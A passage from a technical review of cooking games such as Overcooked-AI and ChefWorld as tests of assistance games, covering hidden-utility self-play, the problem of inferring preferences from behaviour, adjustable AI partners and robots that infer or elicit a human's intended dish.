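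Most of the larger models were better at responding to requests than at making them, and a response was more likely to be right if the request was. In a closer study of the third level, four models usually got the first request right but did worse on later ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B increasingly asked for things too early or repeated earlier requests. When the researchers moved a later step to the top of the recipe, the models handled it much better. The main problem was therefore the chef losing its place in a recipe it could read, not the assistant misjudging what the chef wanted.

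An assistant in this game has little need to judge that. If the chef asks for a sliced pumpkin on the counter, the assistant can do the job well without working out that the order is for soup. The chef alone knows θ and turns it into instructions. People often tell an assistant what they want, and the definition of an assistance game allows this. But a high score here is evidence of clear instructions and accurate responses, and an agent could achieve it without being able to learn anything from watching someone cook.

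The game would not be a good test of inference without the messages either. All the ingredients are on the assistant's side, so a silent chef could show very little about the recipe. The five dishes at the easiest level are baked bell pepper, baked sweet potato, boiled egg, boiled mushroom and boiled sweet potato. The chef could narrow these to two by standing next to the oven, or to three by standing next to the pot. The chef's behaviour could reveal the recipe only if the chef had access to some of the ingredients, as the informed cook does in Demo Cook.

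### How close these games come to assistance

The next table applies the four conditions for a test of assistance.

| Game | Goal varies and the assistant can't see it | Partner knows the goal | Assistant's score depends on it | Best action depends on it, and the partner's behaviour is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible order lists | No | Yes | Yes | The assistant can read the orders, so it needs no evidence |
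| Grounded Coordination | Yes | After reading the indicator | Yes | Yes, if the partner presses the button |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | Yes | After reading the indicator | Yes | Only once the pair has a code |
| Demo Cook | Yes | After reading the indicator | Yes | Yes, through the ingredients |
| Collab-Overcooked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but almost entirely through messages |

Demo Cook comes closest to meeting all four, in a game that researchers already use to study coordination. (Assistance-game researchers had hidden a recipe from one cook earlier, in 2017 and 2018.) But the informed cook differs from a human with her own goal in ways that affect what a score means.

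One difference is that the informed cook has to find out the goal. It can read the indicator only from two cells away, and the recipe changes after a delivery, so for part of the game it may not know the current recipe. If it walks away from the pot, it may be going to check the indicator, so an assistant that treats every move as evidence that the cook already knows the recipe will sometimes be wrong.

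In self-play, the informed cook also learns, alongside its partner and for the same reward, so the two can develop any signals that raise their score. The poor cross-play results largely reflect the harm these private signals do when the partner changes. A person who has never trained with the agent would have no such signals, and might be easier or harder to understand than an unfamiliar agent. Gessler and colleagues released an interface that lets people play the game, but left tests with human partners to future work.

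The program also assigns the goal, as the definition of an assistance game allows, so the experimenter always knows which dish was right. The drawback is that the informed cook has no preferences about the dish beyond that goal. It can't be half satisfied with a substitute or prefer one recipe only slightly.

Finally, the goal is easy to infer when the only recipes are three onions and three broccoli. The first ingredient in the pot reveals the recipe, and even a blind guess is right half the time. The game's rules allow harder versions. Suppose that all four combinations of onions and broccoli are equally likely, and that the informed cook adds the ingredients in random order. If the first is an onion, the probability of three onions rises from 25 to 50 per cent, while two onions and one broccoli has a probability of 33 per cent, and one onion and two broccoli 17 per cent. A second onion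 raises the probability of three onions to 75 per cent. The assistant can be certain only when the third ingredient fills the pot.

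## Variants in which the partner has private preferences

Human players have preferences of their own that the game does not assign. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, starts from evidence in economics and cognitive science that people do not just maximise a stated objective, even a clear one. Fictitious co-play and its successors use practice partners with varied skill and conventions, but all of those partners were trained to maximise the game's score. Yu and colleagues argue that a helpful agent also has to practise with partners who pursue hidden rewards.

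### A cook who wants tomatoes

In the Distant Tomato kitchen, partners can waste a soup by mixing onions and tomatoes, which earns nothing. Three onions cook into a soup in 20 time steps and three tomatoes in 10, and either soup earns 20 points. But the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is quicker overall.

When Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, all the practice partners learned to make onion soup. Training more partners from different starting points would not have helped much, because cooking tomatoes scores poorly. The final agent learned only to fetch and cook onions, so if a person who disliked onions began putting tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions to it and spoiled the soup.

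### Hidden-utility self-play, step by step

To produce partners who behave like this person, Yu and colleagues define a game with two reward functions. The task reward, R_t, is the game's own score. The hidden reward, R_w, belongs to the partner, and only the partner can see it. Their training method, hidden-utility self-play, works as follows:

1. The researchers list events that a cook might care about, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup.
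2. They give each event a randomly chosen weight. A partner's hidden reward at any moment is the sum of the weights of the events that happen.
3. For each set of weights, they train two networks together. One learns to maximise the hidden reward and the other learns to maximise the task reward. They repeat this for 36 sets of weights and keep the 36 biased partners.
4. They count how often each event occurs in each partner's games. Starting from a random partner, they repeatedly add the one that makes the group most varied by these counts, until they have 18.
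5. They add 18 partners trained on the ordinary score. These are early, middle and final versions of six agents from maximum entropy population training (MEP), a relative of fictitious co-play that rewards variety within the pool.
6. They train one final agent, whose network has a memory, with partners drawn at random from this pool of 36.

The weights for Distant Tomato include these:

| Event | Possible weights |
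|---|---|
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10 or 20 |
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0 or 5 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0 or 10 |
| Spoiling a pot that could still have earned points | 0 or 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10 or 0 |
| The game's own reward for an order | Ignored or counted in full |

With the remaining events, the list allows about 35,000 combinations, so 36 is a tiny sample. Yet keeping all 36 biased partners instead of filtering them lowered the final agent's average score with a human model from 160 to 139 in Coordination Ring and from 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit. The researchers attribute the drop to near-duplicates in the unfiltered pool.

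Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs someone who knows the game well enough to list the right events, and that training so many partners takes a lot of computation.

### Clones, scripts and volunteers

Yu and colleagues compared their agent with fictitious co-play, MEP and trajectory diversity, which all train agents with a varied pool of partners. They first paired the agents with the human models that Carroll and colleagues had trained by imitation. The new agent averaged 259 points in Asymmetric Advantages, against 248 for the best alternative, and came within about three points of the best in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The similar scores are unsurprising, because the models were trained only on onion kitchens and Yu and colleagues found that they reproduce just part of the range of human play.

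The researchers then wrote scripted partners with strong preferences, none of which appeared in the training pool. The table gives average scores.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Fictitious co-play | MEP | Trajectory diversity | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato: only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato: splits its time between tomatoes and deliveries | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
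| Many Orders: only puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders: splits its time between tomatoes and deliveries | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |
| Counter Circuit: leaves onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |

In the first row, the new agent and its partner deliver about 14 soups per game, while the other pairs deliver about one. In sample games that Yu and colleagues posted online, the fictitious co-play and MEP agents deliver none. The difference is much smaller in Many Orders, perhaps because a soup of one onion and two tomatoes also counts there, so a stray onion doesn't necessarily ruin the soup.

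Scripted partners have fixed preferences, so the researchers also recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. Over 90 per cent had never played Overcooked. The AI players paused for seven time steps before each move, because people in earlier trials had disliked partners that moved much faster than they did.

The study had two stages. In the first, participants played with all four agents with no time limit or target, so they could try out any preference they liked. They then ranked the agents by how much each had helped. They ranked the new agent first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

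In the second stage, each participant played 24 games and tried to score as high as possible. The new agent did best in Counter Circuit (157 points, against 136 for MEP) and Many Orders (383, against 324 for the next best). In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, it averaged 319, while the others averaged between 322 and 336. These differences are small compared with the variation between games, but almost all the participants in that kitchen called the new agent the best partner. It was the only agent that ever added a tomato to a pot partly filled with tomatoes, and it did so 1.4 times on average.

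Yu and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may adapt to the AI. A player who prefers tomatoes but switches to onions can score well with any of the four agents.

### Whose reward the agent maximises

In a hidden-utility game, as in an assistance game, one player has a reward that the other cannot see. The two games differ in what the agent earns.

| Game | What the partner maximises | What the agent maximises |
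|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | R(s, a; θ), where only she sees θ | R(s, a; θ), the same reward |
| Hidden-utility game | R_w(s, a), which only she sees | R_t(s, a), the game's own score |

In a hidden-utility game, the agent loses no points for disappointing its partner, since an onion soup earns 20 points even if she hates onions. For the agent, her preference is therefore a habit, φ, while its own goal, θ, is the game's score, which is fixed and known. So the training fails the third of the four conditions for a test of assistance.

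The agent has a reason to follow its partner to the tomatoes only because a mixed soup earns no points. If mixed soups also earned 20 points, an agent trained in the same way could drop onions into her tomato soup without losing points.

The separation is even clearer with some of the practice partners, whose hidden reward includes 10 points for spoiling a pot. An agent that shared this reward would help them ruin soups, but hidden-utility self-play trains the agent to deliver soup despite them. This makes sense if hidden rewards are meant to generate varied behaviour, since an agent should be able to cope with many actions that it should not encourage.

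In Distant Tomato, the agent was trained on bonuses as well as the game's own score. For example, it gained 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't carrying one, and it lost 15 points for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The researchers phased out such bonuses completely in the other kitchens but only halved them here. They may partly explain why the agent is willing to finish a tomato soup. But the bonuses depend on what is in the pots and the cooks' hands, so the partner's hidden weights are still not part of the agent's reward.

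Yu and colleagues can answer the criticism that they score the wrong thing, because they consider "human feedback as the fundamental metric". Their reason is that a person with unusual tastes may prefer a plan that earns fewer points, and the score then cannot measure how well the agent served her. Results from Distant Tomato support this view, since participants there strongly preferred an agent that scored no better than the others. The free-play stage is closer to a test of assistance than the scored games are, because it lets people judge an agent by their own standards.

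The participants ranked the agents after training had finished, so the rankings could not influence what the agents learned to pursue. Participants may also have ranked an agent highly for staying out of their way, not only for serving their tastes. The results are also fragile because each kitchen had only 12 participants. Each result is the share of people who prefer one agent minus the share who prefer the other, so one person switching from one agent to the other can shift it by 17 percentage points.

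Later work also keeps ratings separate from training. Zhang and colleagues asked 73 participants about adaptability, frustration and interference. Their agent did best on all three, but it had trained only on the shared reward for soup. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses hidden rewards to generate partners for testing. It always adds the game's reward to the partner's private weights so that the partner will not sabotage the work, while the other player receives only the game's reward. It then selects partners that require different responses from the agent, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same response.

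*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) writes each partner's preference directly into a script. Each partner favours one recipe, such as a tomato and onion salad, and handles only that recipe's ingredients and dishes. The researchers consider this more human-like than the conventions of self-play agents, such as using only one counter.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate a preference from a habit

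A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each move from the current state of the kitchen. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy the partner's best choice. This explains why hidden rewards are a flexible way to generate partners.

The proof runs backwards from the behaviour to the reward. It starts with the partner's policy and finds the agent's best response to it. With the agent's policy fixed, the agent becomes part of the partner's environment, and she faces a one-player problem. The proof then constructs a reward for which her policy is optimal. It assumes that she also gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, so that she chooses better moves more often but not always:

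probability of a move ∝ exp(value of the move / α)

Here α is the weight of the bonus, and the value of a move includes its later consequences. Suppose a cook choosing between a tomato and an onion takes the tomato 90 per cent of the time and the onion 10 per cent. Her behaviour fits a reward that makes the tomato worth α × ln 9, or about 2.2α, more than the onion. The same calculation works for every state and every move. The proof does not fix the reward for the most likely move in each state, so infinitely many hidden rewards fit the same policy.

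The lemma means that a designer who could search all possible hidden rewards would not miss any fixed style of play. It does not cover people who change their behaviour as they learn about the agent, and it does not guarantee that 36 random combinations of weights will include the right reward.

The same flexibility is a problem for an assistant that has to infer its partner's preferences. If every behaviour fits some reward, finding a reward that fits hers does not show that she has that preference. By the lemma, a preference for tomatoes would fit her behaviour whether she takes them because she likes them, because she wrongly believes that onion soup earns nothing, or because she always took them in another kitchen.

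A partner may make tomato soup because she likes tomatoes or because she wrongly believes that onion soup doesn't score. An agent that maximises the game's score can ignore this difference, because its best response depends only on what she will do. An assistant should fetch tomatoes for the cook who likes them, but it might do better to show the mistaken cook that onion soup scores too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person as a reward together with a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skills, mistakes and biases. In the terms used here, the reward corresponds to θ and the planner to φ. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The following explanations all predict the same cook equally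 well:

- She is indifferent to every outcome, and her planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward for exactly the moves she makes, and her planner picks whatever is most rewarding at that moment.
- She gets a penalty for exactly the moves she makes, and her planner picks whatever is least rewarding.

More observation of the partner does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict her behaviour perfectly. They also argue that preferring simple explanations would not rule out the strange ones, which are among the simplest if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. This part of their argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody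 has defined "reasonable" precisely.

They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that observation cannot supply. The tomato-soup example at the start of this reference makes one such assumption, about how often a person who wants soup reaches for a tomato. This assumption links what she wants to what she does, so the robot can use her actions as evidence about her goal.

### Letting people set the preference

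An assistant can avoid much of this problem by letting people state what they want. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an AI cook whose behaviour people can adjust. Both players receive 1 point for each delivered soup. The AI also receives private rewards or penalties for delivering soup, putting onions in pots and filling dishes, with weights that change at random between training games. These weights are part of its input, so one network learns many ways of playing. In the version for people, a weight of 1 means "encourage", 0 means "neutral" and −1 means "discourage".

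The researchers first checked that the AI was a competent partner. They set every weight to zero, hid the controls and had 59 people compare the AI with an ordinary self-play agent. In every original kitchen except Forced Coordination, people delivered more soups with the adjustable agent and mostly preferred it.

In the main experiment, 116 people earned a bonus for each soup. In each of two kitchens, they played three rounds with a partner they could adjust, three with a partner whose fixed settings they could see, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. After each round, they rated their partner on a continuous scale, which the researchers divided into 21 steps. The table compares the ratings of the first two partners with those of the partner with hidden settings, holding the number of soups constant.

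| Partner | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed settings | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Adjustable settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

People found a partner more predictable when they could simply see its settings, but they found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could change them. In the same analysis, each extra soup raised the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings by about 1.2, slightly less than being able to change the settings did.

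In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up points for predictability. This supports the claim that people care about more than the score, although some participants may not have found the best settings in so few rounds.

This AI is trained with a different reward for each setting, so the person's choice is part of its goal. But the AI can read the setting directly and has nothing to infer, as with a visible list of orders. The settings also concern how the AI divides the work, not which soup the person would like.

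### Separating private rewards from ill will

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to recover private rewards from behaviour. A chef who stands in front of the pot may want to cook, or may want to stop a colleague from cooking. With two chefs at work, their model is

chef's total reward = her own reward + λ × her colleague's reward

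where λ is her altruism. It is positive if she wants her colleague to do well, zero if she is indifferent, and negative if she wants her colleague to fail.

Villin and Dimitrakakis compare the same chef's behaviour with different colleagues. Her own reward stays the same, but what she gains by helping or obstructing a colleague depends on what that colleague wants. They prove that this comparison identifies λ exactly, and her own reward up to a constant, if each chef works in two groups whose behaviour differs sufficiently. They also assume that the chefs know each other's rewards and play a near-optimal equilibrium. Armstrong and Mindermann consider assumptions of this kind unavoidable.

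The researchers tested the idea in a small kitchen based on Overcooked, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One earned a reward for delivering, one for cooking, and one for both. Their altruism ranged from −0.25 to 0. The inference method received 1,000 recorded games, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. It assumed only that the chefs played close to optimally.

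The researchers then replaced one chef with an AI that maximised the inferred reward of the chef it replaced, plus a chosen multiple of the remaining chef's inferred reward. They compared the remaining chef's true reward with what it would have been if the AI had known all the true rewards. In the table, 0 is perfect and 1 is the error expected from random guessing.

| Error | Games from three pairs | Games from one pair |
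|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Private rewards | 0.016 | 0.225 |
| Result for the remaining chef | 0.025 | 0.330 |

When the AI used a competing inference method, making it more altruistic did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made her worse off, because the AI had misjudged what she wanted.

Unlike in hidden-utility self-play, the agent's objective here includes the partner's private reward, so an agent that infers this reward wrongly is wrong about θ. But the agent learns the reward from recordings before the game and does not revise its estimate during play. The chefs were also simulated to fit the model. A person might be hostile to one colleague and kind to another, which the model does not allow.

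### Partners with personalities

*CollabBench* (2026) tests large language model agents with partners who have different personalities. To create these partners, it had several language models play with different combinations of the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology. It then grouped similar stretches of play and turned each group into a profile that links a personality to typical actions. A language model checked whether players given these profiles reasoned and acted consistently, and experts reviewed the best profiles.

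The cooking part of the benchmark has 75 games, with 15 profiles for each of five kitchens. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the partner, and the players can send each other messages. Scores were 23.1 per cent lower with partners that had personalities than in the standard game.

Both players know the task. The agent's training reward has two parts, the game's score and a score for each step. The step score is the sum of three equally weighted terms: 1 point if the agent's answer has the right format, 1 point if it chooses to send a message, and up to 1 point from a language model that reads the partner's profile and judges how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agent is.

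The researchers used these rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its average score rose from 87 to 99 as the first cook and from 86 to 102 as the second. The judge's rating of its helpfulness rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in the first role but only from 0.53 to 0.55 in the second. The researchers tested the model in the same five kitchens they used for training, so the results do not show how well the improvement carries over to new ones.

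The benchmark's only test with people used a household game rather than the kitchen. The 15 participants rated the fully trained model higher than a version trained only for efficiency, which they described as efficient but cold.

CollabBench's reward has two parts, a game score and a judge's rating, and the partner's personality is part of the goal only for the rating. The same message to two different partners can earn different ratings. A soup earns the same score whether the partner is anxious or calm, so for the score, personality is only a habit. CollabBench therefore gives the agent a hidden preference to serve, which concerns how the partner likes to be treated rather than what she wants to eat.

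In another test, GPT-5.2 could also see the partner's profile and the judge's marking rules. Its helpfulness rating rose from 1.63 to 2.68 in one role and from 1.88 to 2.34 in the other. Its game score rose from 135 to 143 in the first role but fell from 137 to 135 in the second. Knowing the partner's personality made little difference to how much soup the pair delivered. The marking rules alone may account for some of the increase in helpfulness ratings.

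## Cooking tasks designed as assistance games

In cooking tasks designed as assistance games, the robot's objective is to achieve the human's hidden goal. If the human wants soup and the pair makes a sandwich, both score zero. In hidden-utility self-play, by contrast, an agent can fail to do what its partner wants without losing points.

Two of these tasks are older than Overcooked-AI. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called ChefWorld, and Malik and colleagues published their sandwich-or-soup game a year later. Both teams worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and two of the ChefWorld researchers, Thomas Griffiths and Anca Dragan, later helped create Overcooked-AI.

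### Why doing nothing can mean "sandwich"

In the sandwich-or-soup game, the human can't tell the robot which meal she wants. The sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and the soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomato. Either cook may do nothing on a turn. The robot begins with the meat because both meals need the same amount of it.

Suppose first that she cooks as if she were alone. If she wants soup, she is equally likely to start with any of the three ingredients. If she wants a sandwich, she is equally likely to start with meat or bread. A robot that thinks the two meals equally likely can then learn the following from her first move:

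| Her first move | Probability if she wants soup | Probability if she wants a sandwich | Robot's new belief in a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | 1/3 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Bread | 1/3 | 1/2 | 60% |
| Tomato | 1/3 | 0 | 0% |

The robot can be sure which dish the human wants only if she prepares tomato. If she prepares bread, a sandwich still needs one more unit of bread and soup needs two tomatoes, so the robot has to guess between the two dishes.

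In the best pair of strategies, she always starts with tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. The robot knows this, so when she waits, it infers that she wants a sandwich. Both then prepare bread, which finishes the meal. She can wait because, in a two-step game, soup takes all four of the pair's moves but a sandwich takes only three. A person cooking alone would have no reason to wait.

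### Teaching and reading

Fisac and colleagues call a human "pedagogic" if she takes into account what the robot will learn from her actions, and a robot "pragmatic" if it interprets her actions assuming that she does. They took the idea from cognitive science research on how people teach. A teacher picks examples that will help the learner, and the learner draws stronger conclusions because he knows that the teacher picked them. But the human in a kitchen wants the meal, so she teaches the robot only as far as that helps her get it.

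ChefWorld has spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup requires puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, with no spinach. Salad requires chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. She does nothing on her second turn. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup and the pair completes the meal. A robot that assumes she is acting as if it already knew her goal fails to work out what she wants from the same moves.

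Waiting therefore indicates that the person wants soup in ChefWorld, but in the other game it indicates that she wants a sandwich. The robot can interpret waiting only by considering what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

The model of the human behind this has the same form as the one in Bayesian Delegation:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

where Q is the best result the pair can expect after that action, given her goal and the robot's current belief, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. This makes the calculation circular, because Q depends on what the robot will conclude from her action, and what it should conclude depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the game, and at each step they look for a way of acting and a way of interpreting that fit each other.

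More than one pair of strategies may work. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours works, but so does reversing them if both players expect it. Strangers face the same difficulty in OvercookedV2 when one shows the other an ingredient. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more obvious pairing, but their model doesn't explain how a robot would know which one that is. It also assumes that the human can tell what the robot currently believes.

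### Who deserves the credit

Fisac and colleagues compared the two approaches in games with four possible recipes and simulated humans of varying reliability. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right meal.

| Simulated human | She acts as if alone, and the robot expects this | She teaches, and the robot expects this |
|---|---|---|
| Very unreliable (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
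| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never makes a mistake | 71% | 100% |

The often-quoted comparison, 97 per cent against 46, comes from the third row. Both the human and the robot behave differently in the two columns, so the table doesn't show which of them caused the improvement. Malik and colleagues separated the two effects in their own game, which also has four recipes. In the results below, the robot always assumes that the human makes no mistakes.

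| Simulated human | Robot expects her to teach | Robot expects her to act as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Acts as if alone, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Acts as if alone, some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Success depended almost entirely on whether the human taught. When she did, the pair almost always succeeded, even if the robot didn't expect to be taught. A robot that expected teaching gained little if she didn't provide it. The robot's expectations mattered more when it assumed that she was acting as if alone and also making mistakes. Success with a teaching human then fell to 75 per cent, presumably because the robot dismissed some of her hints as errors.

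The benefit therefore depends on whether real people teach. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each participant worked with two virtual robots on tasks with two to five possible recipes and had two steps to finish each meal. The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other was an "observer" that would just watch.

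Across all tasks, the student's advantage was marginal (p = .08). People succeeded significantly more often with the student when there were five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student, though the labels may have influenced them. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If these reports are accurate, people teach without being asked, and the student did better on the hardest task because it interpreted the same behaviour better. But a two-step task gives people little opportunity to forget or change their approach, and Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

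### From minutes to a fraction of a second

Until 2018, researchers could solve only very small games of this kind exactly, because the imaginary coordinator had to compare too many possible rules for the human to follow. Malik and colleagues found a way to skip most of them. Their method plans backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to each human move. Since the human knows her own recipe, the method can compute her best move directly and discard the others. The same calculation works for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each move depends on how good it is.

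With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the solving time from 394.5 seconds to 0.111. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.3 seconds with six recipes. With three ingredients, the older method hadn't finished after two hours, and the new one took five seconds. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Laidlaw and colleagues have since trained assistants for a much larger building game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives the first learning algorithms proven to be efficient for games that the same pair plays repeatedly.

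The size of the early games also explains why neither has a floor plan or a human model trained on recordings of real play. In the sandwich-or-soup game, the state is only the quantity of each ingredient prepared so far, so the cooks can't collide, block a route or wait at the wrong pot. The simulated humans follow a formula, and their habits, φ, consist only of how many mistakes they make and whether they teach. In Overcooked-AI, every failure comes from φ, while in these games nearly every failure comes from misjudging the goal, θ. A robot could therefore cook the right meal every time in ChefWorld and still coordinate badly in Overcooked-AI's Coordination Ring.

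### What to do while unsure

Laidlaw and colleagues cite *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020) among the sources of the assistance-game approach. In the paper's kitchen example, a robot has to bake a pie without knowing which filling the human wants. While she is too busy to answer questions, the robot should make the dough, which every pie needs, and then wait to ask her before adding a filling. A system that learns the whole reward before it starts to act would not plan this way.

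An assistant can learn which recipe is wanted without losing output if the possible recipes share steps. In the earlier example with two equally likely soups, the assistant lost one soup out of ten because it stood still while it watched. It would have lost none if it could have spent that time on work that both soups needed.

The pie example leaves open when a question is worth the interruption. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose a rule for this. Their robot and a human take turns, and she begins with an action and a vague request, such as "something sweet and healthy". The robot then repeats these steps:

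1. It summarises what she has said and done in one sentence.
2. A large language model lists the dishes that she might be making and gives each a score.
3. If the robot is unsure enough, it asks a question.
4. It looks a few moves ahead and scores each possible action by how well it suits all the likely dishes and her stated preferences.
5. It takes the first step of the best plan.

The robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), where p(g) is the probability of dish g. It asks a question if

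H / log(number of dishes) > current cost of interrupting

The left side is 1 when all the dishes are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. For two dishes with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, it is about 0.47. The penalty for interrupting jumps after each question and then gradually falls, so the robot doesn't ask several in a row. It chooses the question it expects to reduce H the most. If it is unsure whether the dish is oatmeal or a yogurt parfait, it might ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

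Ghose and colleagues count every robot action that isn't part of the human's recipe as a mistake, so the robot can do well only by serving the human's goal, even though it isn't trained on a shared reward. They ran 967 simulated trials in which the human was making one of 30 dishes and the robot didn't have the list of dishes, which took 23 steps on average.

| Robot | Mistakes per dish | How often its top guess was right |
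|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
| Uses only her actions | 11.8 | 50% |
| Uses only dialogue | 13.4 | 57% |
| Full method without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| Full method with questions | 4.1 | 75% |
| Full method with questions and a larger model | 3.1 | 79% |

The full method without questions guessed the right dish hardly more often than the robot that uses only dialogue, but it made about a third as many mistakes. A more likely reason than better guessing is that the method plans ahead and chooses actions that suit several plausible dishes, much as the pie-making robot starts with the dough. The right dish was among its three best guesses 98 per cent of the time, so an action that suited all three was usually safe. When the method could also ask questions, it asked about two per dish and its guesses improved considerably.

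When Ghose and colleagues gave the robot the list of 30 dishes and many examples of how to make each one, it made no mistakes and asked an average of 1.2 questions. But the simulated human never makes a mistake or changes her mind. She also doesn't teach the robot, since she follows a recipe regardless of what it knows.

The evidence from people is very limited. Three members of the research group who had not worked on the project each cooked with a real robot arm, using imitation ingredients and announcing their actions. One asked for "something healthy" and began fetching vegetables. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. She answered "the bowl," and it helped her make a salad, though she marked one of its moves as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to choose each step.

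### Robots that make people show their hand

A robot that can't ask questions can still get the human to reveal her goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next, so the robot can learn a lot from a single action. They measure how much the actions differ by comparing the predicted next actions for every pair of goals and adding up the differences.

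Suppose the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on their way to the counter. If the robot adds something to the pan, it commits to stew, which may be wrong. If it instead finishes fetching the ingredients the dishes share, the only steps left are ones that distinguish them, and the human has to take the next one herself. When she puts the kale in the pan or the bowl, the robot learns which dish she is making. She needn't intend to teach the robot, unlike the human in the sandwich-or-soup game, who chooses an informative action for the robot's benefit.

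The robot looks four moves ahead and weighs both how many dishes an action is compatible with and how much later moves would change its belief about her goal. Ghose and colleagues tested it in simulation with 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average without errors. The table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards decision points | 0.70 |
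| Seeking the most information | 7.02 |
| Steering without remembering earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Adapted Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The last figure is weak evidence of how well Bayesian Delegation works as Wang and colleagues designed it, because Ghose and colleagues had to adapt it to an unknown dish and alternating turns. The lead over the other methods also may not hold in real kitchens, because the robot has the complete list of recipes and a model that learned from 300,000 examples of how to make them. One baseline in Ghose and colleagues' 2025 experiments, an action-only method based on decision points, made 2.1 mistakes per dish when given the list of 30 dishes.

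Removing either half of the robot's objective made it perform worse. A robot that only looked for widely useful actions predicted the dish well but kept avoiding the specific steps that would have finished it. Doing what every recipe needs therefore helps only until the remaining steps are specific to one dish, such as adding the filling.

The tests with a real robot covered two meals, and one of the researchers played the human. For a kale and tomato smoothie, the steering robot took one unnecessary step, while the others took seven or ten. For a nut and chocolate parfait, it took three, while the others took eight or ten. Some of the steering robot's unnecessary steps for the parfait came from fetching berries for a different parfait.

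The rules also force the human to reveal more than she might otherwise, because neither player can wait. She has to do something useful on every turn and soon runs out of uninformative actions. In ChefWorld and the sandwich-or-soup game, she tells the robot what she wants by waiting. A robot designed for a kitchen without waiting couldn't interpret her waiting. Ghose and colleagues list this restriction as a limitation of their study, along with the assumption that people never make mistakes or change their goals.

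They also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot seeker drives a human-controlled hider towards a place where the next move will reveal the hiding spot. On real robots, it caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, compared with more than 50 for a seeker that simply tried to get closer. The seeker infers the hider's goal in order to defeat it, so good goal inference is not enough to make a robot an assistant. The kitchen robot is helpful because its designers reward it for finishing the human's dish.

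### Helping without finding out the goal

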